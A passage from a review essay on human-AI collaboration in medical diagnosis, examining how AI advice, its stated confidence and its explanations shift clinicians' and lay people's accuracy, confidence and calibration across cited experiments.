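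Clinicians do not have to justify their own diagnosis to an AI that only displays one, so justification may be a weaker source of confidence. It would still affect clinicians who must defend a decision to a colleague or write it up in a report.

### When both are wrong

Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024), in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, argue that average accuracy hides different kinds of mistake. In a true conflict, the expert is wrong and the AI is right, so overriding the AI leads to an error. In a false conflict, the expert is right and the AI is wrong, so deferring to the AI leads to an error. In a false confirmation, both are wrong.

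They applied this scheme to a melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, in which 109 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that explained its predictions. Chanda's team published the full counts in a response, *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024).

| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI | Cases | Clinician changed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
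| Wrong | Right (true conflict) | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Right | Wrong (false conflict) | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Wrong | Wrong (false confirmation) | 150 | 19 (13%) |

Without the full data, Rosenbacke and colleagues estimated the rate of false confirmation at 6.6% by multiplying the two error rates. The actual rate was 9.9% (150 out of 1,508). If some lesions mislead both clinicians and the AI, their errors are not independent, even when they diagnose separately. Wies and colleagues still describe the errors as independent because the clinicians made their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. In these data, clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI agreed with them, compared with the 89% that independence implies, and 29% of the time when it disagreed, compared with 32%.

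False confirmations accounted for 131 of the 413 errors that remained after the clinicians had seen the AI's advice. Some of the changes in the table may be unrelated to that advice, because people do not always give the same answer when they read a difficult lesion again after two weeks. The 7% who abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's give a rough idea of how often this happens.

The counts don't measure confidence, so they cannot show that false confirmation made anyone surer. Interviews offer some evidence that it does. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked 11 physicians to think aloud while diagnosing ear infections in 10 patients. The AI was wrong in 40% of cases, and false confirmations made up 22% of all diagnoses. The physicians accepted every false confirmation when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and challenged only one when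 they also saw explanations. One physician, who could not have known which of their initial diagnoses were right, said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes two opposing proposals for when a physician who uses AI for a second opinion should also ask another human. Kempt and Nagel would ask only when the AI clearly disagrees with the physician, while Jongsma and Sand would ask whether or not the AI agrees. In the two-choice example, rechecking only the disagreements would cover 24 of the expert's 30 errors if errors are independent, but only 16 if they are shared. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose basing the decision on the uncertainty and the stakes, even when the AI agrees. However, their simulations of false confirmation assume independent errors, so they probably understate how common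 it is.

### What wrong advice does

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal medicine and emergency physicians eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI. Each participant received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases.

Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Believing that an AI had produced the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, although radiologists rated such advice lower. On the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both diagnoses wrong. Participants were less confident when they relied on wrong advice, so they had some sense that something was wrong. Nobody judged the cases without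 advice, so the study can't show whether they would have been more confident working alone.

The ECG experiment does have an unaided comparison. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), which appears to analyse the same 9,000 readings, found that wrong proposals reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. The cardiology trainees accepted 31% of the wrong proposals, and the others accepted 42%. Wrong proposals lowered confidence and also weakened its correlation with the quality of a reading. That correlation was only 0.21 in both groups without proposals, and it fell to 0.12 among the cardiology trainees and 0.15 among the others.

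In a final round, each ECG came with four proposals, one correct. Confidence was somewhat lower than with a single proposal, and its correlation with quality was 0.23 among the cardiology trainees and 0.18 among the others. Four conflicting suggestions may encourage doctors to think for themselves, since no single one can confirm what they already believed. But this round always came last, and real software may not list the right diagnosis.

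Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the supposed AI was right on all of the first 10 images and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Hospital records show a less regular relationship with experience. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025), physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings. Those with less than 15 years of experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%.

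Disagreement can also reduce trust in the AI rather than self-confidence. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The AI they used was right on 12 of 21 sets of X-rays. Each participant judged three sets, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally with its diagnosis. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 59% to 49% among the students and from 69% to 64% among the qualified radiographers.

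After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds in 33% of cases and qualified radiographers in 19%. Students kept their answer but said the AI had made them reconsider it in another 27% of cases, and radiographers in another 13%. These responses are the study's closest measure of lost confidence, because participants rated their trust in the AI rather than in their own judgment. Average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups. The participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they must have judged the AI by its heatmaps or by comparing its answers with their own, which were right only about half the time. Some of the fall could also be due to missing data, because 16 participants did not give a final rating.

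*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, reports cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. An expert who reacts to every disagreement by trusting the AI less will stay confident in her own judgment and miss cases where the AI could have corrected her.

### When losing confidence helps

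A fall in confidence is useful when it leads an expert who is wrong to look at the case again. It can help even if they don't adopt the AI's answer, because an unsure expert may order a test or ask a colleague, as the dermatologists in Helm and colleagues' study tended to do. If the expert was right, an extra test takes time and money, but switching to the AI's answer replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

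Whether switching to the AI's answer improves an expert's accuracy depends mainly on which of them is more accurate. If their errors are independent, an expert should keep her answer when her confidence in it, before seeing the advice, is higher than the AI's accuracy on similar cases. Counts from Wies and colleagues show how much the benefit of switching varies between clinicians. They looked separately at the 15 clinicians who at least matched the AI's accuracy when working alone and the 20 who did worst.

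| Clinicians | Disagreements with AI | Clinician right at first | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 | 505 | 146 (29%) | 199 | 64 |
| Best 15 | 39 | 26 (67%) | 7 | 12 |
| Worst 20 | 128 | 24 (19%) | 52 | 6 |

Across all the clinicians, switching diagnoses corrected about three errors for every one it introduced. Among the best clinicians, it introduced more errors than it corrected. A disagreement with the AI should have lowered their confidence to about 67% on average, which still made them more likely to be right than the AI, but they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 12 of the 26 cases where their own had been right. The weakest clinicians switched too rarely, keeping a wrong diagnosis in half of the 104 cases where the AI had the right one.

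The real differences are probably smaller than these figures. Each clinician judged only about 14 lesions, and the researchers grouped clinicians by their initial scores on those same lesions, so some people were in the best or worst group partly by luck. Clinicians who want to apply the rule to themselves face a similar problem because, as Wies and colleagues note, it is hard to tell in practice how well a clinician performs compared with others, although years of experience or the number of lesions seen each week may give some indication.

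## The effect of the AI's own stated confidence

An expert deciding whether to switch to an AI's answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right in that particular case. Many systems display this probability, for example as "melanoma, 80%". Programs that sort cases into categories usually calculate such probabilities already, and language models can state one when asked. If the figure is accurate, the expert can compare it with her own confidence and choose the answer more likely to be right. But seeing these figures can also change her confidence in her own answers, even those she gives before she sees the AI's.

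### Confidence moves towards the AI's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 US adults to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone, rating their confidence in each prediction from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they gave their prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's, so all the ratings were of their own unaided answers. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions (80%) and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. Participants' own answers were right 64% of the time.

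The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and 80.4%. The gap narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations when participants worked with the AI. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations narrower than at the start. Participants' accuracy did not change, so they had not improved in a way that would justify the shift in confidence.

Half the participants learned after each question whether they were right, and this feedback weakened the effect. Without feedback, the gap narrowed by 0.53 standard deviations during the AI stage and was still 0.41 narrower afterwards. With feedback, it narrowed by 0.32 during the AI stage and was 0.18 narrower afterwards, though the 0.18 could be due to chance. Feedback probably reminded people of their own accuracy, which for most of them was well below 80%.

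The AI's role made no detectable difference. Some participants used it as an adviser and made the final decision themselves. Others worked with it as an equal partner, and the more confident answer became the final decision. Still others only watched it decide, and watching alone seems to have shifted their confidence.

One weakness of the experiment is that everyone saw the same AI with the same average confidence. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so a general rise in confidence, perhaps from practice, would also have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. However, people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again, so this could have happened without any influence from the AI.

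*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* avoids this problem by randomly varying the AI's stated confidence. In this preregistered experiment (2026), 300 US adults with no relevant training estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with the true answer shown after each one, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each one, and finally 180 with neither.

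All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but each of three groups saw them in a different form. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate program because its developers had trained it on people's probability estimates. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the images. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

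Participants began with an accuracy of about 70% and were much too confident. The researchers' fitted curves imply that answers given at 90% confidence were right only about 65% of the time. In the final test, taken without the AI, that figure rose to about 77% in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy improved by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, so the cautious display changed people's calibration but did not give them an extra advantage in recognising blasts.

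The group had learned to be less certain in general. They showed no sign of having learned which cells were hard to judge, although the AI's probabilities contained information about this. The recalibrated display did not make people more certain, perhaps because almost half of their answers were already at most 10% or at least 90%. The final test was in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted days or weeks.

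### Why the same shift helps some people and harms others

When a person's confidence moves towards the AI's, her calibration improves only if her confidence also gets closer to her own accuracy. Suppose she is right on 60% of cases and her average confidence is 75%, so she is 15 points overconfident. The table shows what happens if her accuracy stays the same and her confidence moves, for illustration, halfway to the AI's.

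| AI's stated confidence | Her new confidence | Her overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 77.5% | 17.5 points |
| 95% | 85% | 25 points |

This calculation does not depend on the AI's accuracy. An AI that states 95% and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it damages the expert's calibration most. An AI that states 65% improves the expert's calibration even if it is far more accurate than that, which is roughly what happened with the cautious display of blood cells.

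The effects reverse for someone who is also 75% confident but right on 90% of cases. She starts 15 points underconfident. Moving her confidence halfway towards 95% reduces the gap to 5 points, while moving it halfway towards 65% increases the gap to 20. An underconfident person can also overshoot. If she is right on 78% of cases, moving from 75% to 85% leaves her 7 points overconfident.

In the income experiment, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI during the stage they shared with it, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer helped them. The other 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI, so moving closer would help at first but could make them overconfident if they moved too far.

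Li and colleagues found that, among the 201, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors. This is almost true by definition, because anyone in that group whose confidence moves towards the AI's also moves away from matching their own accuracy. More confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but not in the later ones (0.06 and 0.03). That could mean people's confidence had become less informative, although the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

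The 90 participants who used the AI as an adviser also gave a final answer after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence in these final answers was 3.0 points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This closer match was easier to justify because 88% of the final answers were the same as the AI's. Participants' first answers had matched the AI's in about 69% of cases. Given that rate and the accuracy of each side, the formulas for two-choice tasks imply that the AI was right about 82% of the time when the two agreed and about 76% of the time when they disagreed. Confidence of around 80% was therefore reasonable for an answer that matched the AI's, but much too high for the answers participants reached alone.

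### Overconfident and underconfident AI

People often fail to notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked participants whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

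Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, who worked through 10 practice photos before the main set of 30. Participants in the first experiment received no feedback. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on the practice photos.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration, without help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Noticed the miscalibration, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
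|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

Without help, participants took the AI's stated confidence at face value. They adopted its advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when it was well calibrated and 40% when it was underconfident. They followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one, so both helped them less than the well-calibrated AI did.

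Most people noticed the miscalibration once they were warned about it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When the AI was overconfident, they lost trust in its predictions as well as its stated confidence, and rejected more of its correct advice, although the predictions were as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to subtract the 10 points by which the AI overstated its confidence and keep using it. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But this can't explain why people who knew that the AI was underconfident still used it too little.

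*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study which found that presenting an AI as more confident than it really was could make people both more accurate and more confident in their final decisions. One possible reason is that people often give an AI's evidence too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did. Someone who gives it half the proper weight on the log-odds scale treats a stated 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, as odds of only 2 to 1. Displaying 94%, or about 16 to 1, would correct for this, but it would make someone who already weighed the AI correctly far too confident.

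In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions, partly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. Exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people give it more weight might therefore make them check its answers less carefully.

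The size of these effects also depends on the task and on what else the AI shows. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the influence of that confidence varied substantially with the quality of the explanation.

### Learning to correct the AI's figures

People can learn to correct an AI's stated confidence if they see often enough whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants brief animations of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if their judgment was correct. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time, and each participant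 did 50 rounds with one of four versions of the AI.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Participants' accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant it was probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The researchers described this learning with a simple model:

Log odds that the AI is right, in the participant's view = *b* + *w* × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

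Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how wrong her expectation was. According to the model, participants at first treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, they treated a stated 50% as about a 13% chance when it came from the overconfident AI and a 92% chance when it came from the underconfident one.

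The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Although average accuracy rose, 44% of the participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn mostly came to ignore the AI's confidence, while those who succeeded learned to treat high confidence as a warning.

Few workplaces would make such learning this easy. A perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone. Feedback was also immediate, whereas clinicians may wait months for the true diagnosis or never learn it. The 10 practice photos in the city experiments may also have been too few to learn from. Because participants could not form a useful opinion about the dots themselves, the experiment measured their trust in the AI rather than their confidence in their own judgment.

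How closely the AI's confidence aligns with people's own may also affect how quickly they learn to make decisions with its help. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for predictions with two possible outcomes, one can learn the best decision rule more efficiently when the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with people's confidence in their own predictions.

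### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

With experience, experts can learn to adjust for confidence figures that are consistently too high or too low. But they can't use the figures to decide which of the AI's answers to reject if the figures don't discriminate between right and wrong answers, as when the AI states 80% for both.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested the effect of how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The 110 participants watched animations of dots in four colours and chose the most common colour. They got 55% right before seeing the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their choice. They saw the correct answer at the end of each of the 100 rounds. Four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, but the AUROC of its confidence ranged from 0.50 (no better than chance at separating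 right answers from wrong ones) to 0.99 (almost perfect). A fifth group had a less accurate AI whose confidence separated the two very well.

The researchers also derived a formula for the accuracy a person could reach by always choosing the answer more likely to be right. The "Predicted" column shows the result for a person who has a 55% chance of being right on every question and knows it.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Predicted | Observed |
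|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With perfect discrimination, the AI's confidence shows which of its answers are right, so a person can accept all 66 right answers it gives in 100 questions and use her own judgment for the other 34. If she gets 55% of those right, she adds about 19 correct answers, for a total of 85. With no discrimination, her best option is to follow the AI every time and get 66. This is why an AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.89 or less.

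How well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones matters less when the person has little to contribute. Someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so she needs the most accurate AI available, even if its confidence figures are poor.

Verbal labels can have a similar effect. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The labels also affected whether people who started with a wrong answer took correct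 advice. The odds that they would reject it were about six times the odds that they would accept it when it was labelled low confidence, but only about half when it was labelled high. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

### What is known about experts

The experiments on confidence alignment, on noticing and correcting miscalibrated confidence, and on the AI's discrimination all used lay participants. Experts may be harder to influence because they have had years to learn how often they are right. None of the experiments tested whether clinicians' confidence in their unaided answers moves towards an AI's stated confidence, or whether such a shift would last.

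The evidence on professionals mostly concerns their decisions or their trust in the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance without them. Agarwal and colleagues also showed radiologists the AI's probabilities, and whether these helped depended partly on how confident the AI was. In research on dermatologists, showing the AI's certainty had only a small effect.

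Training may help people recognise a bad estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents saw risk estimates for breast images, some of them wrong. Advanced residents had about 90% lower odds of following a wrong estimate than early-stage residents. Advanced residents' median confidence rating was 1 for wrong estimates and 5 for correct ones, compared with 3 and 4 among early-stage residents. These ratings measure the residents' trust in the AI's estimates, not their confidence in their own.

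## What explanations add to confidence

An AI can show its prediction alone or with an explanation, meaning anything intended to justify the prediction. In medical experiments, the explanation is usually a heatmap, a few similar cases with the same diagnosis, a list of the signs the AI detected, or written reasoning. Annotated images may have helped make the radiologists in Gaube's study more confident. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers must compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation.

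### How much surer an explanation should make an expert

An explanation can justify more confidence in an AI's answer only if convincing explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a doctor reads the explanation and decides whether it looks sound. If it does:

Odds that the AI is right = odds before reading × (chance of a sound-looking explanation when the AI is right ÷ chance of one when it is wrong)

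The table applies this to an AI that is right on 80% of two-choice cases.

| | Explanation that nearly always convinces | Explanation the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sound when the AI is right | 95% | 90% |
| Looks sound when the AI is wrong | 90% | 30% |
| Chance the AI is right if it looks sound | 81% | 92% |
| Chance the AI is right if it looks unsound | 67% | 36% |

With the first kind, the doctor should accept the AI's answer every time, so she is right 80% of the time, the same as without the explanation. With the second kind, the explanation looks sound in 78 cases out of 100, and she is right to accept the AI's answer in 72 of them. In the remaining 22, she should choose the other diagnosis, which is right in 14. Her accuracy rises to 86%, and if she is calibrated, so does her average confidence.

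The example ignores the doctor's own reading of the case, but its conclusion holds more generally. For anyone who is calibrated both before and after seeing explanations, average confidence rises by exactly as much as accuracy. If confidence rises more than accuracy does, the extra confidence is justified only if the person was underconfident to begin with.

### Melanoma diagnosis with and without reasons

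*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. This is the melanoma study whose counts Wies and colleagues later published. Each clinician judged 14 skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles (nevi), plus one repeat. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, without being told that the images were the same.

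In the first phase, the clinicians worked alone and picked the signs behind each diagnosis from a fixed list. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw the signs the AI had detected, with an outline around the relevant part of the image and a note on how strong the evidence was. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10 each time.

| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
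|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a clinician identified correctly. Almost all the improvement came when clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. Chance could explain both the further 0.9 points gained with explanations (p = 0.34) and the rise in agreement with wrong predictions (p = 0.126).

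Confidence, by contrast, rose by 12.25% when the clinicians saw explanations, compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. This figure appears to be an average of the percentage changes on individual images, which overstates rises. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is a 25% rise, although the mean rating has not moved. The mean ratings that Chanda's team published for two subsets of the images imply that overall confidence went from about 7.5 to 7.8, a rise of 3.5%.

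If each point on the scale stands for 10 percentage points of probability, confidence rose by about 2.6 percentage points and accuracy by 0.9. The p-value for accuracy is compatible with a true gain of nearly 3 percentage points, so accuracy may have risen as much as confidence did. Under the same assumption about the scale, the clinicians were overconfident by about 3 percentage points with the plain AI and 5 with explanations.

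The fixed order of the phases is a more serious weakness. Everyone saw the explanations on their third pass through the same images, so practice with the task may have made them more confident. The study had no group that saw the plain diagnosis twice, so it couldn't measure how much of the rise came from repetition.

Two other possible causes can explain only a little of the rise. The first is the AI's certainty, which the clinicians saw only in the third phase. Confidence rose by 0.28 points on images where the AI had strong evidence and by 0.22 where it had only weak evidence. The second is agreement with the AI, which tends to make experts more confident. Clinicians agreed with it on an extra 2.4% of images in the third phase, so even if agreement raised a rating by two points, it would add only about 0.05 to the average.

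The same group tried again with a better AI in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists judged 16 images with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with explanations. A webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

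The researchers suggest that explanations helped this time because they showed only the AI's most certain sign, whereas the 2024 display could include several uncertain ones. They also suggest it helped that the participants had nothing to do except diagnose. Both reasons are plausible, but judging by the p-values, chance could also explain the difference between gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points. The fixed order is a problem here too, because the dermatologists always saw the explanations on their second pass.

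The dermatologists did not rate their confidence, so nobody knows whether it rose with accuracy. Their eye movements give only indirect evidence of doubt. With the plain AI, their gaze paused on an average of 14.2 places per case when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement therefore prompted about 38% more pauses without explanations and 36% more with them, and explanations did not make the dermatologists noticeably quicker to settle a disagreement.

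### Revealing the explanation after the prediction

A before-and-after design can separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation within a single case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students in science and technology subjects answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The participants were not professionals judging cases in their own field. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the students chose the missing panel from eight options. The explanation was a heatmap in one half of the experiment and text from a language model in the other.

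| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students' accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation (p = 0.010). The explanation seems to have made them surer of answers they had already chosen. After they saw it, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0% on puzzles where the AI was right and stayed at 33.7% on puzzles where the AI was wrong.

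The AI's answer didn't affect average confidence, probably because the effects of agreement and disagreement, which are usually strong, cancelled out. Disagreements were common, and each half of the experiment ended early once a student had disagreed with the AI four times.

As in the melanoma studies, the explanation always came last. Having more time to think, or answering for a third time, might have raised confidence without any explanation. Repetition alone is a less likely cause because the students' confidence had not risen when they answered a second time, although many of them had just seen the AI contradict them. A control group that waited and then answered a third time without an explanation would show whether the explanation itself raised confidence.

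The size of the effect is also uncertain. A rise of 0.2 on a five-point scale is small, and a study of 27 people would have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

### Heatmaps, similar images and written reasoning

Randomly assigning people to different explanations avoids the problem of order, because everyone sees each case the same number of times. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from 2024 that did this. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a nevus, with help from an AI that was right on 10. In the second, 153 primary care physicians typed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 images, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The AI in that experiment was right about 79% of the time.

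Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, three similar images, or a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an early language model that could take images as input. The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy and confidence, in percentage points. For physicians, accuracy is the share of images on which their first diagnosis was right.

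| Shown to the participant | Public: accuracy when AI right | Public: accuracy when AI wrong | Public: confidence | Physicians: accuracy | Physicians: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +1.9 | +25.8 | No significant change |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +0.8 (not significant) | +21.6 | +2.8 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +1.3 | +21.0 | No significant change |
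| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +1.9 | +17.7 | +3.5 |

Members of the public became 1.9 points more confident after seeing a prediction, whether or not it came with written reasons, so the explanations added no detectable confidence. This null result deserves at least as much weight as the increases in the melanoma and puzzle experiments, because it comes from far more people and from a design in which practice cannot favour the explanations.

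Written reasons did affect people's answers. Compared with the prediction alone, they were associated with accuracy 4.8 points higher when the AI was right and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. Whether they improve accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects stay the same size, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. At the experiment's 83%, average accuracy is about 3 points higher with written reasons, even though people follow the AI's mistakes more often.

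The physicians' confidence, by contrast, rose significantly only with heatmaps and written reasons, and their accuracy improved least with written reasons. This is weak evidence that the text made physicians more confident while helping them less. The differences in accuracy between the formats were not significant, and a significant rise in confidence in one group but not in another does not show that the two groups differed.

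Confidence also rose far less than accuracy. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, so they were almost certainly overconfident. With help, their accuracy rose by 18 to 26 points and their confidence by no more than about 3.5, so the gap between the two must have narrowed considerably in every format. An explanation that makes people slightly more confident does little harm to calibration when the accompanying prediction makes them much more accurate.

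Xu and colleagues also report that written reasons improved the physicians' calibration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. However, judging from the p-values, the first figure is based on about 100 data points and the second on fewer than 30, so each point must be a physician rather than an answer. Such a correlation shows that more accurate physicians were more confident, but not that any of them could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With so few physicians in the written-reasons group, the true value of the second correlation could lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

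Low accuracy before the AI's help may also explain part of the difference. When almost everyone scores near zero, accuracy varies little, which limits how strongly it can correlate with confidence. On the images where the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened this correlation among the public but not among physicians, for whom the other formats weakened it.

The researchers conclude that physicians, unlike the public, resist wrong advice. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but it was already low and could not have fallen much. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence of resistance. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong. Counting how often each group switched to the AI's wrong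 diagnosis would have tested the claim directly.

### Seeing the AI before or after deciding

Xu's team also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half of the groups answered without the AI first and then saw its output. The other half saw the output with the image from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the output disappeared. Final accuracy was almost the same either way. The differences, 0.5 points among the public and 2 points among physicians, could be due to chance.

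The order had more effect on the share of participants the researchers call deferential, meaning those who were right only on images where the AI was right. Among the public, seeing the AI first raised this share by 8.4 points on average, though the increase was not significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given written reasons. The researchers take this as a sign that even physicians can anchor on a written argument if they read it before forming their own view.

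With 153 physicians spread over eight groups, though, 19 points is only three or four people. The label is also crude, because the AI was wrong on only two or three images per person, and a physician who couldn't diagnose those images would count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI. Fogliato and colleagues give a firmer reason to think that order matters, because they measured agreement itself and found that radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they diagnosed first.

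### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

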